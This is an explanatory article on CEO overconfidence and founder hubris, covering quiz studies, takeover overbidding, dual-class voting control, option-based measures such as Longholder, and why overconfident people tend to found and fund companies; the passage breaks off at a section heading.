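# CEO Overconfidence and Founder Hubris as Risks of Unchecked Control

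## What overconfidence is, and why control makes it matter

CEO overconfidence is the tendency of some chief executives to overestimate their own ability, prospects or accuracy. The idea entered finance in the 1980s as an explanation for why companies so often overpay for acquisitions. Psychologists and management scholars have since studied its causes and its other effects on companies. Most of the evidence comes from large listed American companies, where shareholders elect a board that can dismiss the chief executive. Some founders, however, keep enough votes to decide every shareholder ballot, so they can go on being wrong for much longer. That possibility has drawn more attention as founders have kept such control over companies that build powerful and possibly dangerous technology, including advanced AI.

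### Three errors under one name

People use the word overconfidence for errors that do not always go together. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) identifies three in the psychological literature. Overestimation is overrating one's own performance or chance of success. In *Overconfident about overconfidence*, Jason Collins gives the example of professional golfers, who typically believe they hole about 75% of six-foot putts when the true figure is nearer 55%. Overplacement is overrating oneself relative to others. Collins also reports that 93% of American drivers rate themselves better than average. Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. In studies that ask people for a range they are 90% sure contains the answer to a question, such as the length of the Nile, the range contains the right answer less than half the time.

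Moore and Healy used quizzes to study how the three mistakes relate, since a student taking a quiz can make all of them. They paid 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University to take 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each, some easy, some medium and some very hard. Before and after each quiz, the students estimated the probability of each of the eleven possible scores, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. They earned more when their estimates were more accurate.

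On the hard quizzes, people scored 0.71 on average but believed they had scored 1.50. They also thought they had done worse than the other person, by 1.36 points more than was true. On the easy quizzes, both errors reversed. People slightly underestimated their own scores (8.64 against a true 8.86) and overplaced themselves by about half a point. Eighteen rounds of feedback eliminated neither error. Overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty. Participants were about 90% sure of ranges that contained the true score 73% of the time.

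The explanation that Moore and Healy offer for the first two errors needs no vanity. Someone who has just taken a quiz has a rough idea of their own score and a much poorer idea of anyone else's, so they fall back on what they expected beforehand, and they fall back further when they guess about others. In the model, a quiz taker who has learned her own score *x* guesses that other people scored

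β*m* + (1 − β)*x*, where β = *v*_L / (*v*_S + *v*_L).

Here *m* is the score she expected everyone to get before she saw the quiz, *v*_S measures how unsure she was about its difficulty, and *v*_L measures how much individual skill and luck vary. Suppose the two variances are equal, so that β is one half, and that she expected 5 and got 1. She will guess that the others got 3 and conclude that she did badly. If the quiz was so hard that everyone got about 1, she is wrong. If she had scored 9 on a very easy quiz, she would have guessed that the others got 7 and thought she had done better than they had, again because she was unsure how hard the quiz was.

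Founding a company or absorbing a large acquisition is hard, so the quiz results alone suggest that leaders would overestimate their chances but suspect that other managers would do better. The second prediction does not seem to fit a chief executive who bids for a rival because she believes she can run it better than its present managers. In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, the economists Malmendier and Tate (2004) give some reasons why executives might differ from students. Executives choose their own projects and so feel in control of the outcome, their wealth and standing depend on the company doing well, and there is no clear measure of managerial skill.

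That is plausible, but Malmendier and Tate start from the better-than-average effect, which is overplacement, while their model is about overestimating returns. In *Overconfidence*, Collins warns against this step, since people's tendency to overrate their driving is no evidence that an inflated forecast led to a particular bad merger. Claims about executives' overconfidence need evidence from executives.

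### Optimism, appetite for risk, hubris and narcissism

Optimism, in the narrow sense, concerns things outside a person's control. A chief executive who expects the American economy to boom is optimistic, while one who expects a new factory to beat its rivals because she chose the site is overconfident. Malmendier and Tate (2007) make this distinction in *Who Makes Acquisitions*, though some researchers call both attitudes optimism.

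Overconfidence is a mistaken belief, whereas appetite for risk is a preference. Two chief executives might each back a drug with a one-in-five chance of working, the first because he knows the odds and likes the gamble, the second because she thinks the chance is four in five. Observers can easily confuse the two motives because the decisions look identical. The same difficulty arises with young men, whose risky choices may reflect only a higher tolerance for risk, according to *Overconfidence over the lifespan*. Better evidence about the drug would change the second executive's mind, if she accepted it, but not the first's, because he already knows the odds.

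Leadership researchers mostly use "hubris" to mean overconfidence in a person with power, usually fed by success and accompanied by contempt for advice. *The Origin of Failure* (2017) links it to grandiose strategies and faith in overly simple formulas for success. Finance economists often use the word more loosely, for any inflated valuation by a manager, whether or not the manager scorns advice.

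Narcissism is a personality trait that combines an inflated self-view with a constant need for admiration. A modest engineer who is far too sure of a safety estimate is overconfident but not narcissistic.

### Roll's hubris hypothesis

According to *Empirical Evidence of Overbidding in M&A*, studies in the 1980s commonly reported that a bidder's shares fell relative to the market around the time of a takeover deal. In 1986 the finance economist Richard Roll offered an explanation, the hubris hypothesis of corporate takeovers, which builds on the winner's curse and does not require managers to be dishonest.

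Thaler (1988) explains the winner's curse with oil companies bidding for drilling rights on one piece of land. Suppose the rights are worth $100 million to any of them, and five companies' experts estimate the value at $60, $80, $100, $120 and $140 million. The experts are right on average. Even if every company bids only 90% of its own estimate, the winner pays $126 million and loses $26 million, because the highest bid comes from the company whose expert overestimated the most.

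A bid for a listed company works the same way, except that the target already has a market price, and its owners will not sell for less. Managers who value the target below that price do not bid, so the bids that do appear come from managers who think it is worth more than the market does. A careful manager would take the gap as a warning that her own valuation may be wrong, but Roll's bidder trusts the valuation and pays. In the pure form of the hypothesis, the takeover creates no value, and the premium over the market price is a transfer from the bidder's shareholders to the target's.

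Overconfidence can make a chief executive more or less likely to buy other companies, as Malmendier and Tate (2015) explain in *Behavioral CEOs*. A chief executive who overrates what she can do with a target usually overrates her own company too, so she believes its shares are priced too low and is very reluctant to pay with new ones. If the company has plenty of cash, she goes ahead; if it does not, she may pass up even a good deal. In large American companies, Malmendier and Tate find that the chief executives they class as overconfident make more acquisitions. The effect is strongest where the company can pay without outside money, so having to ask outsiders for funds is already a kind of check.

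### Sincere error and self-interest

The older explanation for wasteful investment is the agency problem, in which managers knowingly serve their own interests at the owners' expense. Knowledge at Wharton's *CEO Overconfidence and the Urge to Merge* lists the motives attributed to these empire builders: running a bigger company brings them higher pay, more power and more press attention. The standard remedy is to give managers a large stake in the company, so that they lose their own money when it invests wastefully.

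A numerical example shows why this cure fails when the mistake is sincere. Suppose that investing *I* million dollars returns 20√*I* million. The best amount to invest is $100 million, which returns $200 million, a gain of $100 million. A self-serving manager owns 5% of the company and gets one cent of private benefit, in perks and prestige, for every dollar it invests. He gains most by investing about $156 million. If his stake rises to 50%, he cuts back to about $104 million, because he now bears half of every wasted dollar.

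Malmendier and Tate model overconfidence as overestimating returns. A manager who wants nothing for herself but overestimates the return by 20% invests $144 million. The company gains $96 million instead of the $100 million it would have gained from the smaller plan, but she believes it gains $144 million and that the smaller plan would have gained only $140 million. Her stake doesn't affect the calculation, so whether she owns 1% of the company or 75%, she will think $144 million is the right amount for the shareholders.

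Her mistake costs little because it is small. If she overestimated the return by 100%, she would invest $400 million, get back $400 million, and wipe out the whole gain. Mild overconfidence may even help. Managers whose jobs and savings depend on one company tend to be more cautious than diversified shareholders would like, and a little overconfidence can offset that. Malmendier and Tate accept that it may create value this way, though not through mergers.

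These errors need different remedies. Incentive pay and prompt disclosure of accounts address self-interest or hidden information. For a manager who already believes that her plan serves the owners, Malmendier and Tate recommend a more active board or limits on how freely she can spend the company's own cash, both of which give other people some control over the decision.

Viacom's purchase of the film company Paramount in 1994 shows that a large ownership stake does not always stop a chief executive from overpaying. Sumner Redstone, who ran Viacom, won Paramount after a long contest with a rival bidder, QVC. In *What is the Price of Hubris*, Hietala, Kaplan and Robinson (2002) use share price movements to estimate that Viacom overpaid by more than $2 billion, although Redstone owned about three quarters of the company. He bore most of that loss himself, so ordinary agency problems do not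 explain it. Hietala and colleagues do not claim to have proved overconfidence, however. Redstone may instead have gained a very large private benefit, such as the pleasure of owning a film studio, and a single case is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Both may also be true at once, since people can easily and sincerely believe in a plan that suits them.

A chief executive's big stake can also falsely reassure people. An overconfident chief executive is glad to hold the company's shares because she thinks they are cheap. Shares carry votes, so a stake that is supposed to discipline a selfish manager can also make a mistaken one harder to remove.

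### How dual-class shares work

In an ordinary company each share carries one vote, so a founder who wants half the votes must own half the company. The founder's share of the votes shrinks each time the company sells new shares to raise money. Dual-class shares separate voting power from ownership. The company creates one class, usually for founders, with more votes per share than the class it sells to the public, often ten votes to one.

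Suppose a company has 11 million shares. The founder holds 1 million with ten votes each, and the public holds the other 10 million with one vote each, so each side has 10 million votes. The founder has half the votes with only 9.1% of the shares, and one more share would give the founder a majority. If all of a founder's shares carry ten votes and everyone else's carry one, the founder has 10*f* / (1 + 9*f*) of the votes, where *f* is the founder's fraction of all shares.

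| Founder's portion of the shares | Founder's portion of the votes |
|---|---|
| 5% | 34% |
| 9.1% | 50% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 81% |

The founder bears the share of losses shown in the left-hand column. If a founder with one eleventh of the shares pushes through a project that loses $11 billion, the founder loses $1 billion and shareholders who could not have outvoted the founder lose $10 billion. So dual-class shares weaken the founder's financial incentive to act in shareholders' interests, as well as other shareholders' ability to stop mistakes. Shareholders' votes also elect the directors, who appoint and dismiss the chief executive. If directors try to remove a controlling founder, the founder may replace them first.

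Mukunda reports in *Founder supremacy is eroding the discipline of corporate governance*, a May 2026 column, that 41% of the American companies that went public in 2025 had two classes of shares, up from less than 2% in 1980. He also describes the planned terms at SpaceX, under which Elon Musk would have 85% of the votes while owning about 42% of the company. The usual defence of this structure is the one Google's founders made in a letter when their company went public in 2004. They argued that stock markets had become too short-sighted and that founders needed the votes to pursue slower projects.

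Mukunda accepts that account of the problem but rejects the proposed remedy. His examples are Meta and Apple. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds voting control, and its virtual-reality division had accumulated operating losses of more than $83 billion by the end of 2025. Apple always had one vote per share, and its board forced out Steve Jobs, who later said that this had ultimately benefited him. These are illustrations chosen by a critic, and a well-judged gamble on a new technology can sometimes also produce a heavy loss. We cannot tell from the size of Meta's loss what Zuckerberg believed about the odds.

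The harder it is to overrule a leader, the more harm the leader's bias can do. A founder with every vote and sound judgement does little damage of this kind and may protect a good plan that the market dislikes. Even a badly overconfident chief executive may not do much damage if the directors read the figures for themselves. Assessing the risk at any company therefore means finding out how far the leader's judgement departs from the facts and who, if anyone, can stop a plan the leader sincerely believes in.

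The power to overrule a CEO is of little use to someone who can't see that the CEO is wrong. When Steve Case of AOL agreed to merge with Time Warner in 2000, the press at first praised how well the two businesses fitted together. Anyone who agreed with Case then would have had little reason to overrule him. The merged company later wrote down $54 billion, and by 2002, as Malmendier and Tate recall, journalists were blaming the deal on Case's hubris.

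## How researchers measure executive overconfidence

Researchers most often measure overconfidence by how long chief executives keep their stock options. They need a sign of what an executive believed at the time of a decision, because if every failed deal counts as proof of overconfidence, overconfidence will appear to cause failure whether or not it does. Journalists, for example, called Steve Case overconfident only after the AOL merger had failed. The measure must also work for hundreds of chief executives, few of whom would agree to be tested.

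### What an unexercised option reveals

A stock option gives an executive the right to buy her company's shares at a fixed price, the strike price, until an expiry date, usually ten years after the grant. She cannot use the option until it vests, which almost always happens within four years. After that she can exercise it, which means buying shares at the strike price, and then sell them at the market price.

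Suppose a CEO has options on 100,000 shares with a strike price of $100, and the share price has risen to $140. If she exercises now and sells, she makes $4 million before tax. If she waits and the shares fall 10%, to $126, her gain drops 35%, to $2.6 million. If they fall below $100 and stay there, she gets nothing. She can't sell the options to someone else, as an outside investor could, and her contract forbids her to bet against her own company's shares. Her salary, her reputation and much of her savings already depend on the company. A cautious executive who thinks $140 is a fair price will therefore exercise well before the expiry date and spread the money over other investments. If she holds the options until they expire, she probably expects the shares to do much better.

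Malmendier and Tate's Longholder measure classes a chief executive as overconfident if she ever kept a vested option into its final year when it was at least 40% in the money at the start of that year. An option is 40% in the money when the share price is 40% above the strike price, for example $140 for an option with a $100 strike. The threshold excludes options whose strike price is above the market price, which nobody would exercise.

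The 40% figure comes from a model of when a rational executive should exercise her stock options. Malmendier and Tate assumed that she has 67% of her wealth in company shares and a coefficient of relative risk aversion of three. A person with that coefficient would give up about 1.5% of her wealth to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 10% of it. A less risk-averse executive would need a larger gain before exercising made sense, so she could keep an option at the 40% threshold without holding any mistaken beliefs.

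Longholder has a clear advantage over asking executives how confident they are, since the executive backs her belief with her own money. But it is less clear what she believes, because an executive who is merely optimistic about the economy may hold her options too. In the terms of the quiz studies, the measure comes closest to overestimation. It does not show whether she thinks she is better than other managers.

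### The 67% rule and average moneyness

To apply Longholder, a researcher needs the strike price and expiry date of each option package. Many studies use looser rules because they lack those details or want to classify more executives. One variant, Holder67, does not require the executive to hold an option into its final year. In Malmendier and Tate's version, an executive qualifies by failing to exercise an option with five years left even though the share price has risen at least 67% since the grant. This threshold is higher than Longholder's because an option with years to run is worth more to keep.

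Other researchers use average moneyness, meaning roughly how far in the money an executive's vested options are as a group. Until 2006 Execucomp, the main American database on executive pay, gave total option holdings but no strike prices or expiry dates for individual packages, so researchers could calculate only an approximate average from it. Malmendier and Tate warn that this average moves directly with the share price.

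Suppose two chief executives received options at $50 in the same year and have exercised none of them. The first company's shares now trade at $100 and the second's at $55, so the first executive's options are 100% in the money and the second's only 10%. A rule based on average moneyness classifies only the first as overconfident, although both have done the same thing. If the first company then invests more, the cause may be the good news that doubled its share price. Studies that use the average therefore need to control for past share returns.

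### Purchases, words and forecasts

Malmendier and Tate's net-buyer measure classifies an executive as overconfident if, during her first five years in the data, she was a net buyer of her company's shares in more years than she was a net seller. An executive who keeps adding to an already large stake appears to think the shares are undervalued. Ismail and Mavis (2022), in *A new method for measuring CEO overconfidence*, object that she may instead have good reason to expect a rise, or may not mind risk, and that strong past returns can encourage purchases.

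The press measure uses journalists' impressions of a chief executive. Researchers compare the number of past articles in business publications that call her "confident" or "optimistic" with the number that use words such as "cautious", "practical" or "steady". Malmendier and Tate report that the results tend to agree with the option measures but are noisier. Journalists have biases, and an acquisition can change how they write about the person making it. Ismail and Mavis point out that a chief executive planning a bid might also leak stories in which she sounds confident about it.

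Transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives present their results and answer analysts' questions, contain the executive's own words. Software that reads whole sentences, including language models, can classify their tone better than a count of adjectives can. But chief executives are supposed to sound confident when they speak to investors, so a researcher still has to compare what an executive said with what happened to show that she was overconfident.

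Many companies publish forecasts of their own profits, which researchers can compare with the actual results. The economist Clemens Otto scores chief executives by the fraction of their forecasts that turn out too high. Malmendier and Tate note that his scores rise with the option measures, but they advise against reading much into a single miss, which may be bad luck. Keeping a vested option for years involves repeated decisions not to exercise it, while a forecast is a single decision, so only repeated misses in the same direction suggest a bias. An executive can also publish a figure she doesn't believe in order to support the share price, so a forecast that is too high may reflect dishonesty rather than overconfidence.

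Ismail and Mavis apply the same idea to acquisitions. Bidders often forecast synergies, the savings or extra earnings they expect from combining two companies. The forecast error is the operating synergies the chief executive forecast minus those the company achieved. A one-unit increase in this error was associated with a takeover premium about 8% higher. The five-day return on the bidder's shares around the announcement was also 2.86% lower, a difference of about $294 million for the average bidder. Investors reacted before anyone could know whether the synergies would appear, so some of the overestimate may have been visible at the time. After these deals, companies with large errors also spent more on capital projects and innovation, borrowed more and issued fewer shares. Earlier studies found the same pattern at companies run by overconfident chief executives.

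That is fairly good support for the measure, but a shortfall can also come from a recession or a badly managed integration. The measure also can't be applied to executives who never make an acquisition or never publish a forecast. The natural test is whether the same executive makes the same mistake in the next deal, but Ismail and Mavis had too few repeat buyers to run it.

### Finance chiefs' ranges for the stock market

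All of these measures look for beliefs that are too favourable. *Managerial Miscalibration*, a 2013 paper by Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey, used a survey to test for overprecision instead. Each quarter between 2001 and 2011, Duke University asked American chief financial officers to predict the stock market's return over the next year and the next ten years, and to give ranges they were 80% sure would contain the true return. About 80% of the ranges should therefore have contained it, but Malmendier and Tate report that only 36% did. The students in Moore and Healy's quiz study were also too sure of their ranges, but by a much smaller margin.

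The finance chiefs' result is striking, especially from executives who work with financial forecasts for a living. However, everyone who answered in a given quarter was predicting the same market return, so one crash could make almost all of them wrong together. Ten years of quarterly surveys give only about forty starting points, and the periods they cover overlap and include the 2008 crash. The 36% figure is therefore less certain than it would be if the responses were independent, although the gap between 36% and 80% is large. The survey also asked about the market as a whole, which a finance chief cannot influence, not about the executives' own companies.

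Overprecision may even make an executive look modest on the option measures. The more a share price is likely to swing, the more an option is worth keeping, since its owner profits from a big rise but can lose no more than the option itself. An executive who is too sure where the price will be next year sees less reason to wait and may exercise early. Ismail and Mavis object that the Longholder measure could therefore miss executives who are overconfident in this sense.

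### Other reasons to keep an option

An executive who knows something the market doesn't may have good reason to think the shares are worth more than $140, in which case it is sensible to wait. Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina (2021), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, list this among several innocent reasons for holding on. Researchers can check this one, because executives with real inside information should profit from waiting. According to Kaplan and colleagues, Malmendier and Tate found no evidence that Longholders did better than they would have by investing in the S&P 500 index.

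Taxes give every executive some reason to wait, since she owes nothing on the gain until she exercises. Most executives face similar tax rules, so taxes alone do not explain why some wait and others do not. The difference could be how much risk each will accept to delay the tax. Kaplan and colleagues add that some executives use hedging contracts to reduce their exposure, and that some boards require executives to keep their shares until retirement or beyond. Ismail and Mavis suggest that an executive may also wait to reassure the board and investors that she is committed to the company.

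Risk tolerance is harder to rule out. A chief executive who doesn't mind risk would keep her options and might also make bold acquisitions, without any mistaken belief. Malmendier and Tate report that Longholders use less outside finance than their peers and prefer debt to new shares when they do raise it. This is some evidence against risk tolerance, because an executive who thinks her shares are underpriced would behave this way, and a taste for risk wouldn't make her think that. However, debt also magnifies existing shareholders' gains and losses, so a chief executive who enjoys risk might choose it too.

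Another problem is that chief executives can become Longholders only if the share price has risen well above the strike price. Kaplan and colleagues point out that chief executives of struggling companies will rarely qualify, however overconfident they are. Longholders' companies therefore look more successful than those of overconfident chief executives in general, so a study that finds that Longholders perform well may partly be measuring the rise in share price that qualified them as Longholders.

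Once a chief executive has qualified as overconfident, most studies treat her that way for the rest of the period, a practice Ismail and Mavis criticize. This is reasonable if overconfidence is a stable trait. It is much less useful for studying whether success makes people more confident, because the label cannot be removed and can be applied only if the share price has risen.

### The same rule applied to two sets of records

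Malmendier and Tate tested the reliability of Longholder by calculating it from two sources. The first was the reports that American executives must file when they exercise options, covering 1996 to 2012. The second, for the years from 2006, was the lists of unexercised options that companies publish, which by then included strike prices and expiry dates. Both versions should identify the same people unless executives let valuable options expire or the records contain mistakes. Each classed about 40% of chief executives as overconfident, but the correlation between them was only 0.56.

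If each set of records classifies 40 out of 100 chief executives as Longholders, a correlation of 0.56 implies that about 29 people are on both lists and about 11 are on each list alone. So about a quarter of the people on either list are missing from the other. Malmendier and Tate could not find the cause of the mismatch, though the two sets of records agree more closely in the most recent years. If the mistakes are random, they will mostly make the effects of overconfidence look smaller than they are. If they are more common at certain kinds of company, they could make effects appear that don't exist.

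The proportion of Longholders also varies widely with the period and sample. The original data, from large companies between 1980 and 1994, gave about 20%, half the later figure. Chief executives may have become more overconfident during the stock market boom of the 1990s, and the later sample covers more companies. But companies also granted far more options in the late 1990s, which gave executives more chances to qualify as Longholders. Neither figure is therefore a reliable estimate of how common overconfidence is among chief executives. The measure may also become unusable, since companies have been replacing options with restricted shares, which have no exercise decision to study.

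### Comparing Longholders with interview ratings

None of these checks compares option holding with an independent judgement of the executive's character. Kaplan and colleagues could do so because ghSMART, a consulting firm that assesses candidates for top management jobs, gave them its records on more than 2,600 people. Investors and boards pay ghSMART over $20,000 for each assessment, and the fee does not depend on whether they hire the candidate. An interviewer spends about four hours asking for specific examples from the candidate's life, from childhood onwards, and then grades 30 characteristics. Kaplan and colleagues used the 28 that the firm had graded consistently.

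Sixty-seven of these people became chief executives of listed companies. Nine were Longholders, and 25 met the looser 67% rule. Longholders averaged 3.07 out of 4 for listening skills, compared with 3.51 for the other chief executives. They also scored lower for openness to criticism (3.13 against 3.45), organisation (3.19 against 3.62), keeping commitments (3.60 against 3.89), analytical skill, creativity, work ethic and the strength of their networks. Most of this fits psychologists' findings that overconfident people tend to plan too little and discount advice.

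Some of the grades conflict with earlier psychological research, which suggested that overconfident people should be calm under pressure and quick to act. Longholders scored significantly lower on both. The interviewers may simply have thought less of these nine people overall. The 28 grades are strongly correlated, so one low opinion could pull down many of them at once. Twelve of the 28 differences were significant at the 10% level, the loosest in common use, while chance alone would produce about three if the grades were independent.

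Kaplan and colleagues handle the overlap with factor analysis, which replaces many correlated ratings with a few underlying scores. The first score rises with every characteristic, so they interpret it as general ability. Longholders averaged −0.23 on it and the others 0.52, a gap of about nine-tenths of a standard deviation. The two groups did not differ significantly on the remaining scores, which separate people skills from execution, charisma from analysis, and strategy from day-to-day management.

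The link between Longholder and lower ability has two possible explanations. Psychologists have found that less competent people overrate themselves more, partly because they lack the skills to notice their mistakes. If this pattern, known as the Dunning-Kruger effect, explains the link, Longholder measures real overconfidence. Alternatively, a less able executive may simply fail to work out when to exercise her options, without having an inflated view of her company.

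Kaplan and colleagues used investment to separate overconfidence from ability. An overconfident chief executive thinks her company's shares are too cheap to sell, so its investment should depend more on the cash it already has. For each extra dollar of cash flow, companies led by Longholders increased investment by 3.9 cents more than other companies did. Investment also depended more on cash flow at companies with less able chief executives. When Kaplan and colleagues included all four scores in the calculation, the difference for Longholders was 4.6 cents, and the effect of ability was no longer significant. So the Longholder measure seems to capture something besides low ability.

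Nine people are not many, however, and the calculation used only 317 yearly observations. In an earlier version of the paper, Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020) called this part of their analysis "somewhat tentative and suggestive". The interviewers graded 30 characteristics, but not overconfidence itself or appetite for risk. What remains after controlling for ability could therefore reflect a taste for risk or a mistaken belief.

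The looser and alternative measures gave mixed results. Executives who met the 67% rule scored lower on many characteristics, but only four of the differences were significant, and the link with general ability was not. Earnings forecasts that proved too high were associated with lower ability, much as Longholder was. Forecasts given as a single figure instead of a range, which some researchers treat as a sign of overprecision, were not consistently related to the ratings. This supports the view that Longholder measures whether beliefs are too favourable and reveals little about whether they are too precise. Results may therefore differ between studies because their measures capture different errors.

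### Founders without options

The option measure works best for hired chief executives, who receive options as pay and would normally want to exchange them for safer assets. A controlling founder may already own so many shares that options would add little, and so may hold few or none. Malmendier and Tate give a score of zero to every chief executive who does not meet the Longholder test, so a founder with no options counts as not overconfident, whatever he believes about his company.

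Even when a founder has options, holding them is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it is for a hired executive. Keeping a million dollars of options adds considerable risk for an executive whose savings are mostly in company shares, but hardly any for a founder with billions in the company. The founder also has a reason to keep shares whatever he thinks of their price, because their votes let him stay in charge. The net-buyer measure can instead understate a founder's overconfidence. If his shares carry ten votes each, he can sell a lot of them and still control the company, but the measure would count those sales as caution.

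Earnings forecasts help only when the company publishes them. In the study by Kaplan and colleagues, only 28 of the 67 chief executives had usable ones. A company that has never sold shares to the public usually has no market price, no public record of option exercises and no published guidance, so researchers cannot use most of these measures. Malmendier and Tate note that surveys can also reach executives of private companies. A researcher could also collect a founder's dated public predictions, such as when a product will be ready, and check them against what happened, though a founder raising money has a reason to promise more than he expects.

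Scoring executives without options as zero matters most when researchers compare founders with hired chief executives. If many founders have no options, founders will look less overconfident than they are. Researchers can avoid this by comparing only executives who held options they could have exercised, but that excludes founders whose control rests entirely on their shares.

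## How entry, fundraising and promotion favour the overconfident

People usually come to lead a company by founding it or winning promotion, and founders with large plans must also raise money. Each step tends to favour people who overrate their chances. This can happen even if nobody prefers overconfident leaders, because people who are less optimistic about their prospects often never try.

### What new owners think of their chances

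*Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) reports a May 1985 survey of 2,994 American small-business owners, most of whom had started or bought their business about a year earlier. Each owner estimated the odds, out of 10, that their own business would succeed, and then the odds for any business like it. The average was 8.1 for their own business and 5.9 for similar ones. A third were certain they would succeed. About 68% thought their own chances were better than those of similar businesses, and 5% thought they were worse. In most earlier studies, at least half of new businesses had closed or changed hands within five years.

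Well-prepared owners were hardly more optimistic than the rest. Cooper and colleagues looked at nine factors that tend to go with success, such as a college education, experience of running a business and more starting capital. Together, these explained about 1% of the variation in owners' estimates of their own chances of success.

Some of the optimism may be reasonable, because the worst businesses had probably closed before the survey and an owner who sells up has not necessarily failed. Cooper and colleagues also point out that people tend to exaggerate the merits of a choice after making it, so some owners may have become certain only after opening. However, *Does Overconfidence Affect Entrepreneurial Investment?* reports that more overconfident people are more likely to begin setting up a business, and more likely to get it running once they have begun.

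These owners overplaced themselves, unlike Moore and Healy's students on hard quizzes. This is probably because the students had to take every quiz, while people choose whether to start a business. If only those who expect to beat the competition start one, owners will overplace themselves even when the population as a whole does not.

### Entering a contest of skill

In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo (1999) tested whether overconfidence leads too many people to enter a market. In each round, students chose whether to enter a market with a fixed number of winners. The winners shared $50, with more for higher ranks, and every other entrant lost $10. If there are four winners and nine people enter, the winners gain $50 between them and the other five lose $50, so the group breaks even. If a tenth person enters, the group loses $10 overall.

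The experiment ranked students by chance in some rounds and by a quiz in others. More students entered in the quiz rounds. They correctly forecast that too many people would enter, but entered anyway because each expected to finish near the top. Entry was heaviest among students who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. They seem to have overlooked that the other volunteers also thought they were good at quizzes.

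Grieco and Hogarth argue that excess entry can occur without overconfidence, because people like uncertain bets on subjects they feel they understand. Their experiment supports this, although it also shows that people neglect how good their rivals are. Åstebro, Herz and colleagues (2014), in *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship*, describe a similar test by Holm, Opper and Nee with 700 heads of Chinese firms and 200 other people. The heads of firms were more willing to enter contests of skill but on average did not overplace themselves more than the others, so some of them may simply enjoy competing.

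In several entry experiments, people also crowded into contests that looked easy and avoided ones that looked hard. This fits the quiz results and suggests that overplacement draws people into familiar trades more than into difficult technology. Nearly half of the owners in the 1985 survey were in retail. People who found companies to do something very hard have probably overcome doubts that deterred many others.

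### Inventors who carry on after advice to stop

Owners' forecasts are hard to judge because nobody knows the true odds for a particular shop. The Canadian Industrial Innovation Centre came closer to providing these odds for inventors. For a modest fee, its staff rated an idea on 37 factors and advised the inventor whether to keep developing it. Cummer, who ran the centre, reports in *Commercializing Inventions* (1998) a University of Waterloo telephone survey of 1,095 past clients. The centre had told 820 of them to stop, and only 30 of those (under 4%) ever sold anything, compared with six of the 24 inventors with the best rating.

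About half of the people the centre told to stop carried on anyway. Assuming that those who stopped sold nothing, roughly one in thirteen of those who carried on made a sale. The ratings were clearly informative but imperfect, since 30 of the 74 inventions that reached the market came from people the centre had told to stop. Åstebro found, in *The Return to Independent Invention*, that 60% of the inventions that reached the market lost money, while six out of 75 earned returns above 1,400%.

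Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza (2007), in *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit*, found that 29% of inventors kept spending money and 51% kept spending time after being advised to stop. Inventors were more optimistic than a sample of other Canadians and more overconfident, measured by how far they overestimated their own performance on a general knowledge test. Only optimism predicted persistence, and optimists spent 166% more than pessimists after receiving the advice. Past spending also mattered. An inventor who had already spent $10,000 typically spent another $10,000.

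So optimism seems to have kept these inventors going more than confidence in their own knowledge did, though a quiz may be a poor test of how confident someone is in her own invention. Adomdza, in *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, also found that inventors were more likely to persist if they overrated their control over events, and more likely to discount the experts if they had already put in more time.

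Others may carry on because they like being in charge. Åstebro and colleagues describe an experiment at the University of Zurich in which people needed about 17% more money, on average, to let someone else make a decision that affected their earnings. Someone with that preference could sensibly keep running a business that pays less than a job would. Many founders therefore probably dislike sharing control, whatever they think of their own judgement.

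### Why investors back people who are too hopeful

Founders usually think more highly of their plans than investors do, even if they aren't vain. Suppose a hundred people each consider ten business ideas, and their estimates are right on average but sometimes too high or too low. If each person picks the idea that looks best to them, they will tend to pick one they have overestimated. An outsider whose errors are different will find it less impressive. Eric Van den Steen set out this argument in *Rational Overoptimism* (2004). It resembles the winner's curse, except that the choice is among one person's ideas instead of several companies' bids. Investors also choose from many pitches, so the companies that get money tend to be those that both the founder and the investor have overrated.

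Investors can try to find out what a founder really believes by inspecting the invention or by offering pay that depends on success. *Entrepreneurial Optimism in the Market for Technological Inventions* compares the two methods in a model. Suppose a founder must give up $200,000 in salary for a 10% share of a product that will be worth $5 million if it works and nothing if it doesn't. Her share would be worth $500,000 if the product works, so, ignoring risk, she should accept only if she thinks the chance of success is above 40%. A founder who knows the chance is 20% will refuse, but one who sincerely and wrongly believes it is 80% will accept. Investors can therefore use the offer to expose a founder who lies about her chances, but not to distinguish an accurate founder from an optimistic one.

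Venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies with high growth prospects, may not mind overconfident founders, because a fund can do well even if most of its founders are wrong. Hall and Woodward, as cited by Åstebro and colleagues, studied American startups founded between 1987 and 2008 and backed by venture capital. In nearly three quarters of them, the founders' shares ended up worth nothing, but a few enormous successes raised the average value to $5.8 million. A fund with fifty companies can expect something like that average, but a founder has only one company. Hall and Woodward calculate that someone with a normal dislike of risk should turn the opportunity down, so the people who accept must enjoy risk, value something besides money or overrate their chances.

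It is less clear that investors are drawn to confident pitches. According to Not Ltd's *Shark Tank study shows charming narcissists get funding*, founders pitching to wealthy investors on the American television programme were more likely to get a deal if they seemed confident and willing to collaborate. Those who interrupted or became defensive often failed, even with a strong business. Producers choose contestants partly to entertain, so the programme is a doubtful guide to ordinary investment meetings. Chen, Yao and Kotha (2009), in *Entrepreneur Passion and Preparedness in Business Plan Presentations*, found that people judging business plans responded to how well prepared presenters were, not to how passionate they seemed.

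*It's all in the (Sub-)title?* (2020) argues that ordinary crowdfunding backers may rely more on tone because they cannot inspect a product that does not exist yet. It predicts that projects with more certain wording will raise money more often. Even if they do, founders with good products also have reason to sound certain. To show that investors favour overconfidence, researchers would have to compare founders' claims with how their companies turned out.

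The evidence that optimists come forward is therefore stronger than the evidence that investors select them. *Does Overconfidence Affect Entrepreneurial Investment?* also found no significant link between a person's overconfidence and venture funding decisions.

### The most confident of a hundred candidates

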